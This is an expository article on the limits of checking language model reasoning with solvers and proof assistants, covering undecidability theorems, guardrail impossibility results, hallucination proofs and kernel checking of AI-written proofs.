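# Limits of verifying language model reasoning with formal tools

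## Validity, truth and the tools that check arguments

Formal verification of language model reasoning means using logic software to check what a language model writes. Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They produce text piece by piece, and a long answer can read well even when a step in the middle is wrong. Logic software applies fixed rules to statements in an exact symbolic language, so persuasive prose does not affect the result. Researchers and companies use it to check the proofs, programs and everyday answers that models produce.

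Passing a formal check does not establish that an answer is right, because an argument's conclusion can follow from its premises and still be false. Logicians drew this distinction between validity and truth long before there were computers.

### Valid arguments and sound arguments

An argument has premises, the statements it starts from, and a conclusion, the statement that the premises should support. The argument is valid if the conclusion is true in every situation in which all the premises are true. A valid argument can therefore have premises that are false in the actual world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example in which every toaster is gold and everything gold is a time-travel device, so every toaster is a time-travel device. Both premises are false, but the argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if they were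 true.

A sound argument is a valid argument whose premises are all true, so its conclusion must be true. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion by luck. So when a tool rejects an argument, the conclusion may still be right, and someone has to look for a better argument or for evidence against the claim.

An argument's validity depends on its form. If we replace the content words with letters, the toaster argument becomes "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C", which is valid whatever the letters stand for. A machine can therefore check it without any information about toasters. Ordinary grammar often hides an argument's form. "The King and Queen are visiting dignitaries" can mean that the royal couple are paying a visit to some dignitaries or that they are dignitaries on a visit, and different conclusions follow from each reading. Logicians use artificial languages to make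 the form explicit. The most common is first-order logic, which has symbols for "all", "some", "and" and "not", and lets the user name objects and the relations between them.

### Solvers and proof assistants

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches for values that make a set of formulas all true together, or shows that no such values exist. The "theories" are built-in rules for things like arithmetic. If asked for a whole number greater than 3 and less than 5, the solver returns 4. If the upper limit is changed from 5 to 4, it reports that there is no such number. Z3, a free solver from Microsoft, is the one that appears most often in work on language models. Engineers use it to verify programs and computer networks, according to Microsoft Research's *Z3*.

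Microsoft's *Propositional Logic*, a page of the Z3 guide, explains that a formula is valid exactly when its negation cannot be true. To test an argument with a solver, the user therefore enters the premises together with the negation of the conclusion and asks for a situation in which all of them are true. In the toaster example, the solver has to find a toaster that is not a time-travel device. The first premise implies that this toaster is gold, and the second implies that it is therefore a time-travel device, which is a contradiction. The solver returns "unsat", short for unsatisfiable, so the argument is valid. If it had returned "sat", the values it found would describe a counterexample.

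A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof as a person or an AI system writes it in a formal language. Lean is the one most popular with mathematicians, according to the mathematician Thomas Hales in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Leo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its volunteer-built library, mathlib, now holds nearly 300,000 theorems that any new proof can cite.

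Users of a proof assistant such as Lean have to trust only its kernel, a small program that does the final checking. Other parts of Lean may search for a proof by any method, even a badly written one, but they must give the kernel a complete proof in its own minimal language, which it then accepts or rejects. The online guide *What is the kernel?* points out that bugs in the search therefore do not matter. The kernel is also small enough that outsiders can write their own and compare results.

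The two families overlap, since Lean has its own tools for solver-like search. But a solver has to find the answer to a question, while a kernel only has to check a finished proof.

Both tools also work on programs, once someone has written a specification, a formal statement of the conditions the program must satisfy. Lean's home page shows a toy web service with a proof that it never responds at any address outside a list of two. The proof covers every possible request, but it doesn't show that the service works, because a broken service that never responded at all would satisfy the same specification.

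### From an answer to a verdict and back

Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a customer, "You cancelled within a day of booking, so you get a refund." To check this, someone first has to translate it into formulas. Let $c$ be the customer. The airline's rule that anyone who cancels early gets a refund becomes $\forall x\,(\mathrm{Early}(x) \to \mathrm{Refund}(x))$, and the fact that this customer cancelled early becomes $\mathrm{Early}(c)$. The solver receives both formulas, along with the denial of the conclusion, $\neg\mathrm{Refund}(c)$, and returns "unsat". A web page then translates "unsat" back into ordinary language, perhaps as the word "verified" beside a green tick.

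Every system of this kind follows some version of the same process: it translates ordinary text into formulas, checks them formally, and turns the verdict back into ordinary text. When an AI system translates the text into formulas, the step is called autoformalization. The term began in mathematics but now covers translating informal text into logical formulas in general, according to *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025), a review of 81 papers. Autoformalization has advanced quickly in mathematics. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 11 days.

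The guarantee can fail in four places:

- translation, where the formulas do not mean what the text means;
- premises, where the formulas mean the right thing and are false;
- search, where the tool never reaches an answer;
- the checker, where the tool itself is wrong.

### Translation and premises

A faithful translation is a formal text with the same meaning as the ordinary text it represents. No tool can confirm from the formula alone that a translation is faithful. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* with a formula about cubes, in which renaming "Cube" to "P1" throughout makes no logical difference. In the airline example, $\mathrm{Early}$ is also just a label. Whether it means "within 24 hours" or "before midnight" depends on what its writers and readers take it to mean.

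Often there is no single right formula either. Brunello and colleagues give three defensible formulas for "Every student passed some exam". One of them treats "passed some exam" as a single property of the student, so it can't be used to work out which exam a student passed.

Proof assistants have the same limit. Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement" (Lean Language Reference, *Validating a Lean Proof*). *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks. An AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced well-formed Lean for 87.2% of them, but two language models acting as judges, GPT-5.2 itself and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers checked the rejected translations and confirmed that most contained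 real errors, such as a missing hypothesis or a weakened conclusion.

Those figures are already dated. Zhang and colleagues found that when GPT-5.2 judged translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, only 4 of its 54 rejections were translation errors, and most of the rest were the judge's own mistakes. This finding calls for some caution because Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two reviewers that reached it. Spotting a bad translation still looks hard. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to find the defects in formal statements that depend on surrounding definitions. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, found every defect in only 4.5% of the items with two or more defects.

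If the translation is perfect but the airline changed its refund rule last month, the solver still returns "unsat", because the argument is still valid. The argument is no longer sound, because one of its premises is now false, but nothing in the solver's input could reveal that. In Lean, a premise is either a hypothesis in the theorem or an axiom, which is a statement that the proof uses without proving it. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, so a reader can see whether someone has added an extra one, but the reader still has to judge whether that axiom is true.

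Contradictory premises are worse than false ones because they let every conclusion pass the check, which is called vacuous validity. If the airline's documents state both that early cancellers get refunds and that nobody ever gets a refund, then no situation makes all the premises true for a customer who cancelled early. Without such a situation there can be no counterexample, so even the conclusion that the customer gets free flights for life passes.

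### Search and the checker

Besides "sat" and "unsat", Z3 can return "unknown", which means it failed to settle the formulas, according to a Z3 tutorial hosted by the University of Waterloo. An "unknown" is not evidence against the argument. A faster computer would help in some cases, but in others the question itself prevents an answer.

A yes-or-no question is decidable if one algorithm halts with the right answer on every instance. Whether a whole number is prime is decidable, and schools teach a method for it, as Encyclopedia.com's *Computability Theory* notes. The method may be slow on a large number, but it always finishes.

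A question is semi-decidable if an algorithm halts on every yes-instance but may run forever on a no-instance. An example is whether a given program will ever finish. If it does finish, we can find out by running it and waiting, but if it doesn't, no amount of waiting will tell us so, because a program that is still running might finish later.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) describes a procedure for identifying valid formulas in first-order logic. It lists every string of symbols in order of length and keeps the ones that are proofs, so it eventually finds a proof of every valid formula. If a formula is invalid, the procedure never finds a proof and never indicates when to stop looking.

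A checker is sound if it never accepts something that lacks the property it checks, and complete if it accepts everything that has the property. The software engineer Bertrand Meyer, in *Soundness and Completeness*, gives the example of a bank that screens card payments for fraud. The screening is sound if it blocks every fraudulent payment, and complete if it approves every honest one. The bank could trivially achieve soundness alone by blocking every payment, or completeness alone by approving every payment. Achieving both is difficult, and Rice's theorem shows that it is impossible for most interesting properties of programs.

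Meyer also insists that the terms mean nothing until someone specifies the property in question. For Lean's kernel, the property is "this is a proof of this formal statement". The kernel can therefore accept a proof of a mistranslated statement and still be a sound checker. Accepting a faulty proof, however, would be a bug in the one component that users have to trust. To guard against this, the Lean manual recommends using several independently written kernels to check proofs that might be deliberately misleading, including AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed.

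The word "sound" has by now done two jobs, and confusing them causes real trouble. A sound argument has true premises, and a sound checker makes no wrong acceptances. Give the toaster argument to a sound checker of validity that is also complete, and it will accept it, correctly, though the toaster argument is nowhere near a sound argument. "The system is sound" in a product description almost always refers to the checker. (Logicians also call a whole system of rules sound when everything derivable in it is valid, which is close to the checker's sense.)

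### Kinds of evidence

Some of what we can know about these four failures comes from theorems. A theorem about undecidability applies to every possible tool, but it doesn't show how often ordinary questions run into the limit. Analysis of what a solver computes is nearly as reliable. If the solver has no bugs, we can use the definition of "unsat" to work out exactly which conclusions that result supports.

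To measure how often things go wrong in practice, researchers give a model and a solver questions with known answers in controlled experiments and count the successes. The counts hold only for those questions and models, and the results of Zhang and colleagues show how quickly a new model can overturn them. People who audit AI-written proofs can catch a correct proof of the wrong statement, which no kernel can detect, but only in the proofs they choose to read. A single reported error proves that a checker can fail, but no number of reports gives the failure rate, because they leave out the bugs that nobody has noticed.

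Deployed systems are the best place to see how people settle on premises when a business or a court depends on them, but many of the performance figures come from the companies that sell the systems. Whether someone who has read none of a proof *knows* the theorem because a machine checked it is a philosophical question that measurement will not answer.

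## What undecidability theorems rule out

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that whether a program halts is undecidable, meaning that no method can answer the question correctly for every program. Most published claims that nobody can ever fully verify a language model rely on his theorem and two others, by Kurt Gödel and Henry Gordon Rice. The theorems are undisputed, but the claims are less secure, usually because they treat a proof that no method works for every program as proof that no method works for a particular one.

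### The halting theorem

The halting theorem states that no algorithm can correctly answer, for every program $M$ and input $x$, whether $M$ halts on $x$. The theorem applies to programs running on an idealised computer with unlimited memory.

Suppose an algorithm $H$ could determine whether any program halts on any given input. Then we could write a program $D$ that takes a program's text as input and uses $H$ to check whether that program halts when run on its own text. $D$ loops forever if $H$ returns "halts" and stops if $H$ returns "doesn't halt". When $D$ runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what $H$ returns, so $H$ is wrong about $D$ and can't exist.

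*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model that answers every halting question with yes or no must err on infinitely many of them. If it erred on only finitely many, we could put the corrections in a table and check the table before using the model's answer. The patched model would then solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The argument doesn't apply to a model that sometimes answers "I don't know".

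### Rice's theorem

Rice proved in 1953 that, like halting, every non-trivial property of the function a program computes is undecidable. This function may be partial, since the program may run forever on some inputs and return nothing. A property of such functions is non-trivial if at least one computable function has it and at least one lacks it. "Returns the correct answer on every input" is an example. Formally, if $\varphi_e$ is the function that program $e$ computes, then the set $\{e : \varphi_e \in P\}$ is undecidable for every non-trivial property $P$.

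The proof turns any algorithm for deciding $P$ into an algorithm for the halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, sets out the standard version. Start with the function that is defined nowhere, which is what a program computes if it never halts on anything, and assume that it lacks $P$. Some other program $q$ computes a function that has $P$, because $P$ is non-trivial. Now take any program $M$ and input $x$, and write a new program $N$ that does the following on input $y$:

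1. Run $M$ on $x$, leaving $y$ aside.
2. If that run finishes, run $q$ on $y$ and return the result.

If $M$ halts on $x$, then $N$ always reaches the second step and computes the same function as $q$, so it has $P$. If $M$ doesn't halt on $x$, then $N$ never finishes the first step, whatever $y$ is, so it computes the nowhere-defined function and lacks $P$. So $N$ has $P$ exactly when $M$ halts on $x$, and anyone who could decide $P$ for every program could decide halting. If the nowhere-defined function has $P$, the same argument works for the property of lacking $P$.

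Rice's theorem is about what a program computes, not how it is written, so it doesn't apply to easily decided questions such as whether a program's text is under 100 lines long. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but we can still prove that a particular program, such as one that prints 7 and stops, does what it should.

Rice's original theorem covers the results that programs return, but a program can do damage without returning anything. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a version for actions, such as commands to a device. The same construction works because $N$ performs no action while it waits for $M$. Whether a program will ever take a harmful action is therefore only semi-decidable, like halting, and no procedure can list the harmless programs. But we can decide whether a program takes a harmful action within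 its first thousand steps by running it for that many steps.

### Truth and proof in arithmetic

The valid formulas of first-order logic are semi-decidable, but the truths of arithmetic are not, as follows from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931. For any consistent formal system that contains basic arithmetic and whose axioms an algorithm can list, there is a sentence of arithmetic that the system neither proves nor refutes. Either that sentence or its negation is true of the natural numbers, so there is a truth of arithmetic that the system can't prove.

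Gödel's proof constructs a sentence equivalent to the claim that the system can't prove that sentence. The halting theorem gives a shorter proof, if we assume that the system proves only truths. We can write "Program $M$ never halts on $x$" as a sentence of arithmetic. If the system proved every true sentence of this kind, we could run $M$ on $x$ while listing the system's proofs. Eventually either $M$ would halt or a proof that it never halts would appear. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So some program runs forever on some input, and the system can't prove that it does.

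Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to Lean, so if Lean is consistent, some truths of arithmetic have no proof in it. A failed search for a proof is therefore weak evidence against a statement, however long the search went on. Adding an unprovable truth as a new axiom does not remove the limit, because the theorem also applies to the extended system. The limit does depend on the language in which statements are written. Mojżesz Presburger showed around 1930 that an algorithm can decide the truth of any statement about whole numbers that uses addition but no multiplication.

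### Guards on everything a model can write

The theorems bear most directly on language models through a result that Amer and colleagues published in November 2026. It concerns guardrails, the filters that companies put between a model and its users. Their definitions are simple:

- A *generator* is a program that takes a prompt and a random seed and always stops with a finite string. It is *full* if every finite string comes out for some prompt and seed.
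- A *policy* is a set $B$ of forbidden strings.
- A *guard* is a program that reads the prompt and the output and always answers "block" or "pass".
- A guard is *exact* if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.

An exact guard is a checker that is both sound (it passes no forbidden output) and complete (it passes every permitted one). Amer and colleagues prove that, for any full generator, an exact guard exists if and only if $B$ is decidable. They also prove that if $B$ is undecidable, every guard errs on infinitely many strings, so a sound guard blocks infinitely many permitted strings and a complete guard passes infinitely many forbidden ones.

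One direction of the first part is immediate, since if $B$ is decidable, the guard can run the algorithm that decides it. For the other direction, suppose we have an exact guard $F$ and want to know whether some string $w$ is forbidden. $F$ only has to be right about prompts that could have produced $w$, so we first search for such a prompt. We go through all pairs of prompt and seed in a fixed order and run the generator on each until it outputs $w$. The search always ends because the generator is full. We then run $F$ on that prompt and $w$. Its output must be correct, so this procedure decides $B$.

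The second part reuses the correction table, this time for any guard run on each string with the prompt that the search finds. If the guard were wrong on only finitely many strings, a table of corrections would turn it into an algorithm for $B$, and no such algorithm exists. The guard therefore errs on infinitely many strings. If it never passes a forbidden string, these errors are all permitted strings that it blocked. If it never blocks a permitted string, they are all forbidden strings that it passed.

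A policy that bans a list of phrases is decidable, but by Rice's theorem, a policy that forbids programs according to what they do is not. The policy closest to verifying a model's reasoning forbids every false sentence of arithmetic and permits every true one. By Gödel's theorem, neither the forbidden nor the permitted sentences are even semi-decidable. These limits still apply if the guard enforcing the policy is a second language model, because that model is also a program. They also apply to a guard that makes random choices. If the policy is undecidable and the guard always halts, it is wrong with probability at least one half on some output.

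Amer and colleagues note that the theorem concerns the number of strings a guard gets wrong and gives no lower bound on the average error. For any probability distribution over outputs and any $\delta > 0$, they describe a guard that passes nothing forbidden and blocks a permitted output with probability below $\delta$. The guard passes the permitted strings in a finite set that covers more than $1-\delta$ of the probability, and blocks everything else. Building it requires knowing which strings in the set are permitted, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can determine this for every finite set.

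Deployed models also violate the fullness assumption because they stop at some maximum length. They have finitely many possible outputs, so an exact guard exists in principle, however hard it may be to find. The theorem takes the policy as given, so even an exact guard enforces only the policy as written, which may not be what its writers needed.

Undecidability theorems imply that nobody can keep an unrestricted promise to block all falsehoods and nothing else, but not that any particular product must make mistakes. Amer and colleagues recommend replacing rules of the form "never output X", where X is defined by meaning or effect, with a tolerated error rate under stated conditions of use. They also point out that moving the check to a different place can remove the difficulty. A monitor that checks every action of a running program, and can stop each one, enforces a ban on specified actions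 exactly, because it doesn't have to predict what the program will do.

### Why every model errs on some possible truth

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no model can avoid hallucinating, meaning producing something false. In their setting, a ground truth $f$ assigns one correct answer to every string, and a model passes through states $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$ as it trains on more examples. Each state is a program that always returns an answer. They prove that for any such model, there is a computable ground truth for which every state gives wrong answers to infinitely many strings.

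The proof is a diagonal argument. List all strings as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ and let $f(s_i)$ be a string that differs from every answer $h_0, \dots, h_i$ give to $s_i$. Then each $h_j$ is wrong on $s_j$ and all later strings. Since we can compute what each state answers, $f$ is computable.

This $f$ exists only to contradict the model, and a different model requires a different $f$. For any fixed computable truth, some program gets all of it right, namely the program that computes it. The theorem therefore shows that no training method can learn every possible truth. Xu and colleagues also conclude that real models must hallucinate in the real world, because their formal world is part of the real one. This doesn't follow, since a model that would get some conceivable set of facts wrong need not get the actual facts about sharks or airline refunds wrong. The halting argument of Mohsin and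 colleagues is better in this respect because it uses one fixed truth that no model can get entirely right, but it covers only halting questions and only models that must answer.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their theorem. It does not apply to errors on problems that a model can solve, which presumably include most of the wrong dates and invented citations that people complain about. A model that never answers also does not hallucinate, and *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) similarly argues that "I don't know" shouldn't simply count as a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues also exempt models that get information about the truth from outside their training examples, for instance from a database or from symbolic logic, and this exemption includes a model with a solver attached.

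A model can answer infinitely many questions wrongly and still have a negligible probability of error. If the number $i$ comes up with probability $1/2^i$, for $i = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, then the numbers above 100 form an infinite set whose total probability is $1/2^{100}$. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that for any ground truth that gives every question an acceptable answer, some training method pushes the probability of error as close to zero as you like, given enough correct examples drawn from the same distribution as the questions. The method is memorisation, and the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions, so it is impractical. But it is enough to show that the diagonal argument can't explain the errors we see. If a model hallucinates often, the cause lies in its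 data or its algorithms. Neither paper shows how often a real model will be wrong.

### Systems that may abstain

A system that can answer "don't know" avoids the undecidability results that assume it must always answer, but abstaining limits which problems it can solve. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain. It is trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem instance for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can have all three properties.

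Let $A$ be a system that reports whether a program halts on every input. Panigrahy and Sharan define a program $G$ that takes as input a program $P$ and a record $T$ of a run of $A$. If $T$ is a genuine record of $A$ concluding that $P$ always halts, then $G$ runs $P$ on the pair $(P, T)$ and returns an output different from $P$'s. Otherwise $G$ halts immediately.

If $A$ is accurate, $G$ always halts, because it runs $P$ only after $A$ has correctly certified that $P$ halts. But $A$ can never certify that $G$ halts. If it did, with record $T$, then $G$ run on $(G, T)$ would have to return something other than its own output. That is impossible, so $G$ would never halt on that input, and the certificate would be false. $A$ therefore has to abstain on $G$, even though anyone who trusts $A$ has a short proof that $G$ halts.

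The human's advantage here relies on being given the premise "$A$ is accurate" without having to prove it. Similarly, a friend who is asked "Will you answer this question with 'no'?" has no truthful yes-or-no answer, but a bystander who sees the friend stay silent can truthfully answer "no". The bystander doesn't have to be cleverer to do this, because the question is about the friend's answer. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that humans surpass every possible machine, and they note that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

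Within its definitions, though, this result does apply to real machines. A second version concerns whether a program halts within $T$ steps, which is always decidable. Provided again that we may assume the system is accurate, an accurate deterministic system that runs for less than $T$ steps, minus a small constant, must abstain on one such question. It must do so even though a short proof of the answer exists. Letting the system give probabilities instead doesn't help much. If a system always halts and the halting probabilities it states are within 0.25 of the true ones, it still abstains on some program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99. Any sound checker of program behaviour will be incomplete in this way, but the known examples are programs that refer to the checker itself.

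### Certifying a whole model

A more ambitious goal is to certify an entire model as aligned, meaning that it behaves as it should on every input. Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that a procedure for this can have any two of the properties sound, complete and tractable, but not all three. Tractable means that the procedure's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. She calls this a trilemma and derives it from two theorems.

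Agarwal's first theorem is that a sound and complete procedure must be slow. She applies Rice's theorem to transformers powerful enough to simulate any program, but concedes that deployed models aren't in that class because they have fixed context windows and finite precision. For deployed models, she relies on a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that checking certain properties of simple neural networks is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured, no algorithm can do this in polynomial time for every network. This limit is real, but Agarwal is wrong to extend it to every non-trivial property. For example, whether a network outputs 1 when all its inputs are 0 is a non-trivial property, and a single run of the network can check it.

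Agarwal's second theorem is that a sound and fast procedure must reject some aligned systems, because it can test only finitely many inputs. Her example is a system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 whenever the number exceeds a threshold $\theta$. The system counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. Systems with $\theta = 0.04$ and $\theta = 0.06$ give the same outputs except on inputs between those values, so a tester who never tries such an input can't tell them apart. But Agarwal defines the procedure as receiving the system itself, so it can read $\theta$ directly and compare it with 0.05. The proof works only for a verifier who can only query the system, which may well be true of an outside auditor but isn't true of a developer who holds the model's weights.

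Agarwal also trained a network with 32 hidden units and tried to certify it with a fast, sound method. The method succeeded on regions covering up to 49% of the area where the network was supposed to be safe, and failed on those covering 64% or more. These failures show at most the limits of this one method. The network was right on only 95% of test points, so the method may have failed because the network really was unsafe in part of the area.

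Gumbau Mezquita extends the trilemma to answer the objection that real hardware is finite. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list the first-order sentences that hold in every finite structure, and Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware. He accepts that safety is decidable for any single finite configuration, though perhaps only with an enormous amount of computation. But an operator needs a guarantee only for the machines it owns, and there are finitely many of them. He also overstates how much computation is needed. He concludes from the conjecture P ≠ PSPACE that some checks have no sub-exponential procedure, but the conjecture excludes only polynomial-time ones.

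The other extension concerns systems that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for a broad class of update rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its safety status will survive the next update. The proof correctly applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its status under the update". He then concludes that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. This is false, because the lack of an algorithm that works for every program does not rule out a proof about a particular one. Let "safe" mean "halts on every input", and suppose each new version, on input $y$, runs the old version on 0 and on $y$, returns the common result plus one if the two results agree, and otherwise loops forever. This rule meets all of his conditions. If the first program always returns 0, the next version always returns 1, the one after that always returns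 2, and so on. The system never stops changing, yet a one-line induction proves that every version halts.

### Every program and this program

The impossibility view is most convincing when nobody controls which questions come in. Companies offer chatbots as general assistants, so users may ask about any program, and the models write new programs that no one has examined. A guarantee to check all of this correctly would have to cover the whole class of programs, which the theorems rule out. Amer and colleagues note that a low average error offers little protection if an adversary is looking for the failures. Retraining a system to handle the awkward program of Panigrahy and Sharan doesn't solve the problem either, because the same method yields another awkward program for the new system.

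Verification can still be computationally hard when the system is finite. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of one idealised kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required grows exponentially in the worst case. The paper describes its evidence as "general worst-case results" and says that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions.

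Undecidability theorems such as Rice's concern all programs at once, so they do not rule out proving a property of a particular program. For example, engineers proved the whole seL4 operating-system kernel correct because they had only one program to verify and could use everything they knew about it. People who build systems can also choose programs that are easy to check. Amer and colleagues observe that if every program a model writes is sure to halt within a number of steps that we can compute from its text, then we can decide whether it is harmful on a given input by running it. Restricting only the programs' format does not help if they can still compute any computable function.

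The reply is logically correct, but it doesn't make any particular program easy to verify. Somebody still has to find a proof, and no theorem guarantees that they will find one in time or that one exists in their chosen system. A checker that accepts only what it can establish will also be incomplete. It will reject some correct answers, and no improvement in engineering will change that over an unrestricted range of questions about programs or arithmetic. The theorems of Turing, Rice and Gödel still allow a checker to be sound, meaning that it is right every time it accepts, especially if it only has to check a proof that someone else supplies.

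## Why a supplied proof can still be checked

Undecidability theorems concern answering questions when no proof is supplied. A search for a proof in first-order logic may never end, because there is always a longer candidate to try. A supplied proof has a finite length, so a checker can compare each line with fixed rules and stop at the end.

### Checking three lines

David Hilbert defined formal proofs about a hundred years ago. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives the definition: a proof is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements. If $A$ and $A \to B$ have both appeared, $B$ may come next, a rule that logicians call modus ponens. To check an argument, we add its premises to the axioms. Here is the airline argument, with the refund rule already applied to customer $c$:

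1. $\mathrm{Early}(c)$
2. $\mathrm{Early}(c) \to \mathrm{Refund}(c)$
3. $\mathrm{Refund}(c)$

The checker finds lines 1 and 2 in the list of premises. Line 3 is not in the list, so the checker looks for two earlier lines that yield it. Line 2 consists of line 1, an arrow and line 3, so the checker accepts the proof. If the second premise were $\mathrm{Refund}(c) \to \mathrm{Early}(c)$, no pair of earlier lines would yield line 3. The checker would reject the proof, and it would stop in that case too.

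With $n$ lines, there are at most $n(n-1)(n-2)/3$ such ordered pairs to try, or about 332 million for a proof of a thousand lines. A computer can check them all, whatever the statements are about. More generally, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that for any formal system, an algorithm can decide whether a given finite sequence of formulas is a proof in that system. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns what programs compute, whereas following the rules is a property of the text itself.

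Finding the three lines can be much harder than checking them. There is no way to calculate, from the length of a provable formula in first-order logic, a maximum length for its shortest proof. If there were, we could decide whether any formula is provable by checking every text up to that length, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed in 1936 that provability in first-order logic cannot be decided. Some provable formulas therefore have shortest proofs that are enormously longer than the formulas themselves. Even a known maximum might not help much, because with an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about $10^{170}$ texts of 100 symbols.

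### Proofs from an untrusted model

Finding the proof is therefore left to whoever supplies it. This can be an untrusted language model, because the check doesn't depend on how the model found the proof. A bad proof wastes only the time it takes to reject it, unless it exploits a bug in the checker. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) calls this worry theoretical so far. The undecidability theorems still apply to the model, so, like any other program, it can't correctly determine for every statement whether a proof exists.

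Finding a proof can take far longer than checking it. Mathematicians looked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, for 167 years. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of 17 million lines in Lean. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes. An independently written kernel called nanoda accepted it in 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 processor threads. Another independent kernel, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads.

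Establishing that the 17 million lines are a proof did not require anyone to read them, but someone had to make sure that they prove the right statement and that the files contained nothing that could tamper with the check. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the statement in the mathlib library, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. The kernels ran on an inert export of the proof, which malicious code in the original files could not reach.

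Checking always ends, but it can take a long time. In Lean, a single step can require a long calculation, because the kernel treats two expressions as the same if computing them gives the same result. A proof can use $2+2$ in place of $4$ without further argument. *Growing Mathlib* (2025) warns that such comparisons can lead to arbitrarily complex computations. Five of the 175,187 modules in the Riemann proof exceeded the default step limit of one checker, lean4lean, and passed when Sutherland raised the limit. Ordinary mathematics takes little time to check. De Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that con-leche checks all of mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

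Blanqui and Vaishnav (2026) note in *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* that whether two expressions count as the same is undecidable in Lean's ideal theory, which is another departure from Hilbert's simple picture. Any checker that always halts must therefore miss some cases. For instance, Lean's kernel may verify that $a$ equals $b$ and that $b$ equals $c$, but not that $a$ equals $c$. It can then reject a proof that obeys the ideal rules, and the user has to add $b$ as an intermediate step. Users almost never run into this, and it makes the kernel incomplete but not unsound.

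### Restricting the language

Getting an answer without a supplied proof requires a compromise, such as using a language so limited that an algorithm can settle every question in it.

| Language | Question | Status | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | Is the formula valid? | Decidable | The number of cases doubles with each new letter |
| Linear integer arithmetic | Is the statement true? | Decidable | The worst-case time is at least doubly exponential |
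| First-order logic | Is the formula valid? | Semi-decidable | The search may never end if the formula is invalid |
| Nonlinear integer arithmetic | Does the equation have a whole-number solution? | Semi-decidable | The search may never end if there is no solution |

Propositional logic joins whole statements with words such as "and", "not" and "if". Each statement is either true or false, so a program can check whether an argument is valid by trying every combination of true and false. Thirty statements give about a billion combinations, and 300 give about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Good solvers skip most of these, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Propositional logic also cannot express "every customer", so the airline would need a separate copy of its refund rule for each one.

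Linear integer arithmetic, the language that Presburger proved decidable, has "all" and "some" but allows multiplication only by fixed numbers, so $3b$ is allowed as short for $b+b+b$. The algorithm removes "all" and "some" one at a time, for example by replacing "there is a whole number $x$ with $y = x + x$" with "$y$ is even", until only a calculation with definite numbers remains. The rewritten statements can become extremely long, and every algorithm for this language takes a very long time on some inputs. The language can express a baggage fee of 30 dollars per bag, but not a rule where both the fee and the number of bags are unknown, because the total is then a product of two variables.

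First-order logic can describe any objects and relations, but it is undecidable. Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked in 1928 for an algorithm that would decide whether a formula is valid. Turing showed how to write, for each machine, a formula that is provable exactly when the machine eventually prints a zero. An algorithm for validity would therefore determine whether any given machine ever prints a zero, which no algorithm can do.

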